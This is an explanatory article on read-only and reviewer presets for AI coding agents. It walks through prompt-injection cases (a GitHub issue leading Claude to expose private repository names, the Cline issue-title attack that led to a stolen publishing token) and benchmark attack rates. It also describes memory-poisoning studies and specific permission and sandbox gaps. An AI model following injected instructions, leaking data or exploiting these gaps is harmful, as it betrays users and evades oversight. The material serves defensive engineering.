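# Restricted tool permissions for AI agents that read untrusted content

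## What is a restricted agent preset, and why would anyone need one?

A restricted agent preset is a named, reusable configuration that gives an AI agent a fixed and reduced set of tools and permissions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. Its tools are the actions that the surrounding software can perform for it, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. A read-only preset lets an agent inspect material but not change it. A reviewer preset is for judging code or documents and reporting findings. Several coding agents now ship with such presets. People use them mainly when an agent must read text written by strangers, because that text may contain instructions and the agent may follow them.

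Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated the problem in May 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track bugs. They filed an issue (a bug report or request) in a user's public repository. Writing as an admirer who thought the project's author deserved more recognition, they asked for the public project pages to describe the author and list the author's other work. The user then asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to look at the issues. Claude followed the note's instructions, went through the user's other repositories, including private ones, and opened a public pull request (a proposed change) that revealed the private repositories' names. The programmer Simon Willison brought the case to a wider audience in *GitHub MCP Exploited* and warned that such attacks need not be sophisticated to work.

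Nobody stole a password here. The agent had valid access to everything it touched, and the user had asked for something harmless.

### How an agent comes to follow a stranger's instructions

The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, offers it tools and controls which of the model's requests are carried out. In a case like the GitHub one, the harness starts with a single text containing its developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model continues that text with output that includes a request to use a tool that fetches issues. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the text so far. The model then continues the longer text, perhaps with a request to read another file or open a pull request. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool request.

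By the second pass, the user's request and the stranger's note are in the same sequence of text. The harness labels the parts, and developers train their models to give the user's words more weight than the contents of a fetched page. But the model learns this preference in training, and nothing in its design guarantees it. Database programmers had a similar problem with text typed into web forms, which a database could run as commands. They solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. This solution isn't available for a language model, because it has no separate channel for data.

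Forbidding a model to act on anything it finds in a document wouldn't help either, because some tasks depend on instructions in documents. An agent that fixes bugs, for example, should follow the steps in a bug report for reproducing the bug and the instructions in the project's documentation for building the software. So the model has to judge case by case whether an instruction serves the user's task, and an attacker can write the instruction so that it seems to.

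Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that redirects the agent from its user's task to an attacker's. An agent following such text is a hijacked agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, calls this the "indirect" form and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override the developer's rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The attack starts when the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to pick a victim.

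### Lowering the chance of a hijack and capping its damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Engineers call the potential damage the blast radius. For a hijacked agent, this is the most damage it could do with its permissions.

Training and filters both make an injected instruction less likely to succeed. Anthropic runs classifiers that check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In some products, another classifier examines the actions the model requests and blocks dangerous ones. These defenses are all statistical, so some attacks will get past them.

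Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do. If the harness does not offer a tool for opening pull requests, no text in a bug report can add one. A sandbox limits what a process can reach. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces that limit, even when the agent runs a program that the harness's designers did not foresee. Permissions and sandboxes can have faults, but more persuasive wording does not help an attacker get past them.

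The two quantities have been moving in opposite directions. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and that its developers got more done as a result. Agents that control a web browser also have a wide blast radius. They can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these actions.

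Asking a person to approve each action may not be enough protection. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first allowed reads but asked for approval before writes, commands and network access. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 gives a stronger reason for hard limits. A researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection, and the filters had little to catch because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking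 the outgoing request.

### How often attackers succeed against current models

Developers have made hijacks much rarer since 2025, but hijacks are still possible. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack checks in a test that found the attacker's intended effect. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a rate of roughly 0.1% against Claude Opus 4.7 on single attempts, and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure. A rise of roughly this size is expected. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or 9.5% for *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 100. Real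 attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. But an agent that reads public bug reports all day can face many attempts, so the single-attempt rate is the wrong one to plan around.

The September 2026 system cards contain newer numbers from a Gray Swan benchmark, built from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. The attacks are meant to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or spend money.

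| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The ranking is only rough. OpenAI's figures come from 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's from 1,804, and Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their injection filters. The scores also depend heavily on which attacks are in the set. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts when it came out. By September it scored 4.8% on a version of the test to which Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

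OpenAI's in-house results look better than those from outside tests. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in 480 still succeeded against Astra. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train Astra's resistance, so Astra should do well against them.

The results are much less reassuring against an attacker trained on the model's own tasks. Anthropic published results for a new, stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's attacking program, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1 without injection filters, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, including at least one in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the filters on, the rate dropped to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 scenarios. Opus 5 did worse without filters, with 90.93% of attempts succeeding.

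Every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 test hit an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking misuse redirected about 64% of the test's requests to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. That is a good result for the newer model, but users can't rely on it because they don't control which model reads the bug report.

Anthropic acknowledges that Shade had unusual advantages. It trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the target's setup and risks detection with each new attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages measure how often attempts succeed in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in the field. At the other extreme, no attack worked on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with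 ten attempts each, once Anthropic had switched on both its injection filters and its check on outgoing actions. However, those attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to Fable 5.1.

All of these figures may already be a little out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. The range matters more than any single figure, because the same model can look nearly immune or badly exposed depending on who attacks it and how long they prepare. An attack success rate of one in a thousand is tolerable if the worst outcome is a misleading summary, but hard to accept if the agent has credentials for a company's servers.

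### Least privilege, the confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Limiting the damage is a much older idea than the language model. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege in their design principles for secure systems. The principle is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage without anyone having to predict how a program will go wrong. Summarising the issues in one public repository requires only permission to read those issues. The agent in the GitHub demonstration could also read the user's private repositories and publish changes, and the attack used both.

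In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a problem that least privilege alone does not explain, and named it the confused deputy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to alter that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

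Like the compiler, an agent reading a stranger's bug report acts with its user's authority on a request from someone else. Hardy's remedy was to attach authority to each request, so that a program handling a user's file would use only that user's rights. An ordinary agent harness doesn't record whether the user or the bug report prompted the model to request a pull request. The remaining, blunter option is to give the agent that reads strangers' text as little authority as possible, which limits what a stranger can do through it.

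Willison's rule of thumb for deciding which authority to remove first is what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and the ability to send information out. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines all three, and GitHub's official connector for language models provided all of them. An agent that reads bug reports from the public can't avoid exposure to malicious instructions, so protecting it has to involve removing its access to private data or its ability to send information out, and preferably both. Engineers call data leaving the agent's environment egress. It is easy to underestimate because it includes any output others can read, as well as network traffic. In the GitHub case, the data left through a pull request.

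The trifecta test covers data theft but not sabotage. An agent with no secrets and no network connection can still delete a project's files if it has a tool for doing so, so a read-only preset normally also removes the ability to write files and run commands.

An agent this restricted cannot fix the bug it has read about, and somebody usually wants the bug fixed. The common solution is for an agent with fuller permissions to start a subagent, a second agent with its own context and tools, to do the reading under a restricted preset. If the user's agent in the GitHub case had used a subagent that could read only one public repository's issues, a subagent following the admirer's note could not have listed the private repositories or published them. It could still have returned a false or slanted summary to the more powerful agent.

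## How do today's agents define and enforce read-only and reviewer presets?

A preset for reading untrusted text is useful only if its limits still apply after the text has hijacked the model. Developers can set those limits in five places: the prompt, the list of tools the harness offers, the rules the harness applies to each request, a sandbox around the programs the agent starts, and the credentials the agent receives. Two agents labeled "read-only" can have their limits set in different places, and they will then behave very differently once an attacker controls the model.

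### Where a restriction can sit

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to add a sentence to its prompt. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies a project and proposes changes before making any. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher reports that the file-editing tools were still available in this mode, although he had assumed the harness made the tools read-only. The agent apparently used one of the editing tools to write its plan. The only enforcement he found was a short extra prompt and recurring reminders to edit nothing else. Such instructions give no protection once an agent has been hijacked.

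A tool list limits what injected text can make an agent do, because the text can't add a tool that the harness doesn't offer. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's input, according to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026. But a hijacked agent can still use each remaining tool for anything that tool is capable of, so a single powerful tool can make the whole list permissive.

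Rules let the harness decide on each request separately. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. On some personal setups, an add-on the user has installed can override a denial, but text the agent reads cannot.

A rule that denies a whole tool still works if the agent is hijacked. Denying particular shell commands is weaker, because the rule matches the command's text against a pattern, and the same program can usually be started in more than one way. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. An ask rule leaves the decision to the user, who may have stopped reading the prompts closely.

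For finer control, users can attach a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool request and that can refuse it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* includes an example of a database reader whose only tool is a shell. Its hook refuses any command containing a database keyword that changes data. This is another check on text. Claude Code also skips a subagent's hooks, but still runs the subagent, if its definition comes from a project folder the user hasn't yet trusted. An automated run doesn't count as trust. A scheduled job on a freshly downloaded project could therefore start the database reader with its shell but without its hook, leaving only the session's other permissions to restrict it.

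Claude Code can use the sandboxing features of macOS and Linux to confine shell commands and every program they start. The limits apply however a command is worded, so a hijacked agent can't write outside the sandbox by rewording the command.

But the sandbox may restrict less than the user expects. According to Anthropic's May 2026 *Sandboxing* documentation, sandboxed commands could by default write anywhere in the working directory and read almost the entire computer. The sandbox did not cover Claude Code's built-in file tools, which relied on the permission rules. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless a setting made the sandbox mandatory.

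Credentials are the layer furthest from the model, because an outside service enforces their limits. A GitHub access token that permits only reading one repository can't open a pull request, no matter which program uses it or what the model outputs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter approach in the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. A setup phase can use secrets and the network to install software, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent phase starts, so a hijacked agent can't leak them. An agent on a programmer's own computer is harder to protect this way, because programmers often keep credentials in ordinary files that the agent may be able to read.

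### Explore, Plan and plan mode in Claude Code

Claude Code has two built-in subagents for reading. Explore searches a codebase, and Plan gathers background while the main session is in plan mode. As of November 2026, Anthropic describes both as having read-only tools, with the Write and Edit tools denied. It doesn't list the remaining tools, so it's unclear from the description whether either subagent has a shell.

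Anthropic mainly recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, and lists enforcing constraints as one benefit alongside lower cost and reuse. If a user or project defines its own subagent called Explore, Claude Code uses that one, with whatever tools its author chose, so the name doesn't guarantee read-only access.

Plan mode has changed since Ronacher examined it. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the harness now blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The agent can still run shell commands to explore. Where a classifier is available, it reviews these commands by default. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set, which includes commands that list or search files.

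In one exception, Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's blocks, which brings back the situation Ronacher found. This happens when users start Claude Code in a terminal with the option to bypass permission checks, even if they don't switch the bypass on. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit or a shell command anyway, the harness runs it without asking, apart from a few cases such as deleting the home directory. The blocks remain in automated runs and in the chat panel of the VS Code editor.

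When the user approves a plan in plan mode, the same session switches to a mode that allows edits, usually one that no longer asks about each edit. The agent's input still contains everything it read while planning, including any injected text, although an optional setting lets the user clear that material when approving. Using a separate read-only subagent reduces the exposure, because the agent with editing tools receives the subagent's report rather than everything the subagent read.

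### A reviewer that can only read and search

Users can define their own subagents in a text file with a short header of settings followed by a prompt. This one is for reading bug reports:

```
---
name: issue-reviewer
description: Reads a bug report and the code and reports likely causes
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
---
Give the file and line for each likely cause. Do not change anything.
```

The `name` line identifies the subagent, and the main agent uses the `description` line to decide when to give it work. Only the `tools` line restricts the subagent, by listing every tool it may use. Read opens a file, Grep searches inside files, and Glob finds files by name. The text below the header is the subagent's prompt, so a hijacked reviewer can ignore the instruction in its last sentence.

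Suppose this reviewer tries to follow instructions in a bug report to delete the project's tests and post the source code on a website. It can do neither, because it has no tool that deletes, runs or sends anything. It can still read files and write anything in its report. It may also be able to read files outside the project. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews risky requests in place of the user, file reads outside the working directories need no further approval once the user has approved the first one. A separate setting blocks these reads.

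Small changes to the header can undo the restriction:

- A subagent without a `tools` line inherits every tool available to subagents. Claude Code ignores header fields it doesn't recognize and reports no error, so typing `tool` instead of `tools` would give this reviewer the full set.
- A line that only forbids Write and Edit leaves the shell in place, along with any tools from MCP servers, which are outside programs that supply tools to agents.
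- A `memory` line gives the subagent a folder of notes that persists between sessions. Claude Code then enables Write and Edit so that the subagent can maintain the notes. It also loads the start of the main notes file into the subagent's prompt on later runs, so a hijacked reviewer could leave instructions for its successors.
- Adding the Agent tool lets the reviewer start subagents of its own, and those may have tools that the reviewer lacks.

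### The same reviewer with a shell

Reviewers often have good reasons to want a shell. They may need to run a project's tests or compare two versions of the code. One of the sample code reviewers in Anthropic's documentation has a shell, and adding it changes a single line:

```
tools: Read, Grep, Glob, Bash
```

Anthropic gives four tools to an example Claude Code agent called `safe-researcher`. They include Bash, which runs shell commands, but not Write or Edit. Anthropic describes the agent as unable to edit or write files. It does lack the dedicated tools for doing so, but the shell can start other programs that create, overwrite and delete files or connect to the internet.

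According to Anthropic's page on permissions, rules that protect particular files do not apply to a script that opens the files itself, and withholding the web-fetching tool does not prevent network access while the shell is allowed. The session's permission mode, rules and sandbox therefore now determine what this reviewer can change, rather than its tool list.

The table shows what Claude Code does if the reviewer is hijacked and tries to use a shell command to delete an existing source file in the project. The results apply when the user has added no rules or hooks, has not turned on the sandbox and has not set a separate mode for the reviewer.

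| Main session's mode | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses |
| Accept edits | The deletion goes ahead without a prompt |
| Auto | A classifier decides; by default it should block irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session |
| Plan | A classifier or the user decides, except in terminal sessions where bypassing is available |
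| Bypass permissions | The deletion goes ahead without a prompt |

Anthropic designed accept-edits mode for people who prefer to review changes afterwards. It automatically approves common commands for moving, copying and deleting files in the working directory. A user who turns it on to speed up the main agent also turns it on for the reviewer.

A reviewer running in the sandbox can still change project files, because the sandbox allows writes in the working directory by default. Claude Code also normally runs sandboxed commands without asking, since the sandbox limits what they can do. In Manual mode, turning on the sandbox can therefore remove the prompt that would have stopped the deletion, although it does protect files outside the project. A reviewer with a shell is unable to alter the project only if the sandbox forbids writes there.

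### Which permissions a Claude Code subagent inherits

A subagent's header can include a `permissionMode` line, but Claude Code honors it only in some cases, so it can't always make a reviewer stricter than the session that starts it. If the main session is in Manual or don't-ask mode, the subagent generally runs in the mode its header names, though the header alone can't let it bypass permissions. If the main session is in auto, accept-edits or bypass mode, Claude Code ignores the header and runs the subagent in the main session's mode. If the main session is in plan mode, its subagents normally run in plan mode too.

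Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code in auto mode by default, so the session's mode now usually overrides a reviewer's own `permissionMode`. A reviewer defined with `permissionMode: plan` will run in auto mode in such a session. The session's mode doesn't override the `tools` line. A reviewer with only Read, Grep and Glob doesn't gain a shell when the user chooses a looser mode, so the tool list is the safer place for the restriction.

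In auto mode, the classifier checks a subagent's task before it starts, its riskier actions as it runs, and its work and report at the end. When Claude Code itself sends these requests to the classifier, it removes the contents of files and web pages so that hostile text can't reach the classifier directly. If the classifier flags the final report, Claude Code still delivers it to the main agent, with a security warning at the top. These checks may catch a hijacked reviewer that has shell access, but Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

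### Codex and its separate approval policy

OpenAI puts the restriction mainly in the sandbox. As of June 2026, Codex has a sandbox mode, which determines what the agent's commands can access, and a separate approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. In read-only mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write, the usual mode for local work, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the project. The sandbox limits apply to any program that Codex starts, such as a version-control tool or a test runner.

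The two settings combine in ways that their names don't make obvious:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | Codex reads files and can ask to edit, run commands or use the network |
| Read-only | Never | Codex reads files and has no way to ask for more |
| Workspace-write | On request | Codex edits and runs commands in the project and can ask to go outside it |
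| Full access | Never | Codex has no sandbox and asks for nothing |

The "never" approval policy is permissive with full access, but it is the strictest policy available with the read-only sandbox, because a hijacked agent can't talk the user into an exception. OpenAI lists "never" with the read-only sandbox for automated jobs. Under the on-request policy, a read-only agent can go beyond reading if somebody approves its request. The user can also send approval requests to a second agent, which checks them for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, and destructive actions. The user then has fewer requests to review, but exceptions depend on another model that can make mistakes.

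Codex's workspace-write mode lets the agent edit the project but keeps the version-control records and the folders that hold Codex's own configuration read-only. A hijacked agent in that mode could damage the source code but couldn't use an ordinary file edit to loosen the project's settings for the next session.

Codex runs commands without network access by default, both on the user's computer and in OpenAI's cloud. Users can turn network access on, and local commands then have unrestricted outbound access unless the user also enables a proxy that limits which sites they can reach.

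Codex controls web search separately from network access for commands, so an agent can look things up while its commands remain offline. By default, Codex searches an index of cached web results that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. An attacker who puts up a malicious page therefore can't be sure that Codex will see the current version, or any version. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted, since a cached page can contain hostile text. Users can switch to live search or disable the tool, and live search becomes the default when they give Codex full access.

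A read-only sandbox covers only local commands. Codex relies on approvals when it uses connectors to outside services. It always asks for approval before a call that the connector labels as destructive, and may ask before other calls that declare side effects. A reviewer that can't write to the disk might still be able to post a comment or close a ticket through a connector, if the connector offers that action and the approval settings allow it.

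### Reviewers as Codex subagents

OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on March 16, 2026, as Willison noted in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (2026). Codex's built-in `explorer` is the closest equivalent of Claude Code's Explore. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes it as "read-heavy", which doesn't guarantee that it can't write. For a firmer limit, a user can define a custom agent and set its sandbox mode to read-only, as OpenAI does in its sample code reviewer.

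That reviewer is designed almost the opposite way from the Claude Code reviewer with three tools. It can run commands, subject to the approval policy, but the operating system stops them from changing files. This suits inspection that needs a shell, such as looking through a project's history. Running tests may be a problem because many tests write temporary files.

A parent session can override a Codex subagent's read-only setting. The subagent inherits the parent's sandbox policy unless its own file sets another. But when Codex starts a subagent, it reapplies any sandbox and approval choices the user made during the session, even if the subagent's file is stricter. A reviewer defined as read-only can therefore have write access if the user has switched the session to full access. The three-tool reviewer in Claude Code would keep its limits in the equivalent situation, because its restriction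 is not part of the permission mode.

OpenAI is also testing permission profiles as a replacement for the older sandbox settings. A permission profile is a named policy that combines rules about files with rules about network destinations. It can make particular files unreadable, which the older modes don't do by themselves. The two systems don't combine, and OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that if any loaded configuration file still contains the older sandbox setting, Codex generally uses that setting instead of the profile. A leftover setting could therefore leave a file of secrets readable when its owner thinks a profile has blocked access to it.

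### How common read-only modes are

Most coding agents have some form of read-only mode, but users usually have to turn it on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, surveyed 40 coding harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source, using material collected up to August 31, 2026. They confirmed a read-only mode in 31, which was opt-in in 30 and on by default in only one.

The figure of 31 is better read as a minimum, because the other nine harnesses may also have such a mode. The researchers rated a mechanism "unknown" rather than "absent" when the evidence was missing or contradictory. Across all ten security mechanisms they studied, 53% of the ratings for closed-source products were unknown, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

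Two researchers and three language models independently rated each harness from its documentation, command-line materials and, where available, source code. A rating needed agreement from at least three of the five, and the researchers decided the 18 of 400 cases without a majority. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers scored 0.91 with each other and the three models scored 0.67. A language model's reading of a manual is weak evidence for a claim about security, but the models had to cite the passages they relied on, and a program checked that those passages existed.

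Controls on outside tools, by contrast, were active by default in 22 of the 29 harnesses where the researchers confirmed them. They could confirm filtering of injected instructions in only four harnesses. So someone who installs a typical coding agent and has it read public bug reports can't count on either a filter or a read-only mode being on.

The survey by Zhu and colleagues defines read-only mode broadly, as any read-only, plan or preview mode that suppresses lasting changes in the operations it covers. Such modes can differ greatly in what they cover and which layer enforces them. The researchers also attacked six of the harnesses with the mode on and off, which is a better test of the protection it gives than checking whether the mode exists.

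## What damage does removing tools prevent?

Removing a tool prevents the damage that a hijacked agent could do only with that tool. Developers can work out what that damage is by assuming that the model will follow any instruction in the attacker's text. *Inside the lethal trifecta* (McKerchar, 2026) recommends that companies start from this assumption, by analogy with network security, where defenders stopped expecting to keep out all malicious software and began planning for intrusions.

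### Tracing what a hijacked agent could do

A team can work out what damage removing tools would prevent by first listing every tool the agent has and every credential it could reach. For each one, the team records the most it can do, whatever its intended use, and then traces what each effect could lead to. If the agent can write a file, for example, the team needs to know which people and programs will later open it, and what permissions those programs have.

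If the bug-report reviewer has a shell and runs without a sandbox on a programmer's laptop, it can use the shell to read the files where the programmer keeps cloud credentials. It can then use those credentials to log in to the company's cloud account and delete what it finds there. The cloud account is part of the blast radius even though it appears nowhere in the reviewer's configuration.

A hijacked agent can do four kinds of damage: change things, leak information, leave something behind that influences later sessions, or mislead whoever reads its output. The table applies the method to four typical agents. The three restricted ones have no web search, connectors to outside services, or tool for saving memories.

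| Agent | Change | Leak | Persist | Mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Anything the user's account can change, including online services | Anything the account can read, sent anywhere | Memories, instruction files, programs that start with the computer | Yes |
| Workspace-write, no network | Files in the project, including tests and build scripts | Its report, and project files that someone later publishes | Project instruction files, and code that runs later | Yes, including with rigged tests |
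| File reader, no network | Nothing | Its report, which can include any file it can read | Nothing, unless the harness saves its output | Yes, with real details from the files |
| No tools | Nothing | Its answer, which can include only what was in its input | Nothing, unless the harness saves its output | Yes |

The workspace-write agent is more dangerous than its row suggests. It can't reach the network, but it can alter a test or build script that the programmer may later run outside the sandbox, which would give the attacker's code the programmer's own permissions. Removing the agent's write access prevents this delayed attack as well as the immediate damage.

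Removing file access from an agent that can only read files gains less. It limits what the agent's answer can reveal, but it also stops the agent from looking up the code that a bug report describes. Removing tools can't empty the last column, because an agent is only useful if someone uses its output.

### Rules that outlast the session

Persistent attacks are easy to overlook because nothing visible happens at first. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) defines an agent system's persistent state as whatever survives one session and can be accessed by later ones. This can include memories, project files and the databases behind the agent's tools.

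Coding agents vary in how much of this state they write themselves. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the agents' source code, found no memory across sessions in five of them, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Gemini CLI has a tool that appends to an instruction file, and Cline has one that creates new rule files. A tool for saving memories is therefore a write tool, even in a preset without file-editing tools. Codex extracts memories from past sessions, so anyone who uses it to read hostile text should check whether it will extract memories from that session too.

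In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens once a hostile rule is in such a file. They planted rules in the workspace of a fictional software engineer and gave Claude Code and Codex ordinary tasks, running each combination of model and rule ten times. One rule called for code that would expose the engineer's private login key, another for a software package with known vulnerabilities, and a third for recommending a particular credit card.

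Stronger models tended to follow the harmful rules that looked like routine project work. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 ever wrote the key-exposing code, but Claude Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable package in nine of ten runs and GPT-5.5 installed it in eight. GPT-5.5 also recommended the card in all ten of its runs.

A model that refused to follow a rule didn't necessarily remove it from the file. Opus 4.7 recognized the credit-card rule as an injection and suggested deleting it, but left the decision to the user. The rule was still in the file at the end of nine out of ten three-session sequences, so a weaker model could find it in a later session. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more compliant over time, writing the key-exposing code in 60% of first attempts and 100% of second attempts, apparently because the code from the first attempt now looked like the project's normal style.

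An attacker still has to get the rule into the file. Gadgil and colleagues found that outside text rarely made the agents overwrite their instruction files. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had more success with the agents' built-in memory. In one case, an agent read a note that named a new payee for future expense summaries. The researchers then removed the note, started a new session and asked for a routine summary.

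Once a rule of this kind was in memory, it changed the later decision in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of cases on average, the decision changed, the agent completed the task, and nothing in its behavior looked odd. These percentages exclude cases where the rule wasn't saved to memory, and the first task made saving it more likely by asking the agent to adopt a workflow convention. The models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also old by the time of the study.

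Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5. They used an image on a mock shopping page to ask the agent to remember to favor the lowest-scoring option. In a later session, the agent favored that option in 40% of all cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

Unlike a workspace-write agent, an agent that can only read files and has no memory can't plant such a rule, though it may obey one planted in another session. Codex protects its configuration folders in workspace-write mode, but OpenAI's published list of protected paths doesn't include AGENTS.md, the project instruction file that Codex loads at the start of each session. In the *Bad Memory* tests, GPT-5.2 moved the planted installation rule into AGENTS.md without being told to, treating it as a legitimate requirement. McKerchar advises companies to log every write to an agent's memory as a security event.

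### The Cline incident

The best-documented case of a hijacked agent causing damage beyond its own job involved Cline, an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated job on GitHub to sort bug reports. Whenever somebody opened an issue, the job started Claude and put the issue's title into the prompt. Claude had tools for reading and writing files, running shell commands, and fetching and searching web pages. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore add text to the prompt of an agent that could run shell commands.

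In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) showed how an attacker could use an issue title to reach Cline's official releases. In the title, the attacker could instruct Claude to install a software package the attacker controlled. The package's installation script would then run the attacker's code before Claude could inspect it.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the bug-report job could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't push code, and it ran on a temporary machine. A separate job held the credentials for publishing new versions and used them every night to release a test build. But GitHub gives a project's jobs a shared cache of files that they reuse to save time. Code running in the bug-report job could force out the genuine files and put doctored ones in their place. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials,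 which also worked for regular releases.

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach the company, without success. Meanwhile, someone else noticed Khan's tests in a public copy of the repository. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue that an unknown person opened on January 28. The issue's title closely followed Khan's test text. Between January 31 and February 3, the nightly release job failed in ways that Khan recognized as signs that someone had tampered with the cache.

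Khan published the flaw on February 9. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, so the exposed token stayed valid. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program that users hadn't asked for. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later because it had come from an ordinary account instead of Cline's automated release process. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours after the unauthorized release. *Cline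 Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

Opinions differ on how bad this was. Cline stressed that OpenClaw is not malicious, that its own program was otherwise unchanged and that nobody had accessed user data. Likhith considered it dangerous to install OpenClaw on someone's computer without asking, because it keeps running in the background with access to the terminal and the whole disk. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) treats the release as a demonstration, but adds that it could have delivered a program that steals credentials in the same way. The harm was small because of what the intruder chose to install, and Cline's defenses did little to limit it.

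### Which steps each preset would have stopped

SafeDep also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the intruder stole the token. The following comparison assumes the route Khan described, which Bargury's evidence supports.

Giving Cline's agent full access would not have prevented the attack, because it already had nearly full access. Its GitHub credentials were limited, but the attack bypassed those limits through the cache.

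A workspace-write agent without network access could not have downloaded the attacker's package. The attacker could have asked Claude to write and run the code itself, but that code could not have reached GitHub's cache service either. The attack would probably have ended there, unless a later job step outside the sandbox ran or cached a file Claude had altered.

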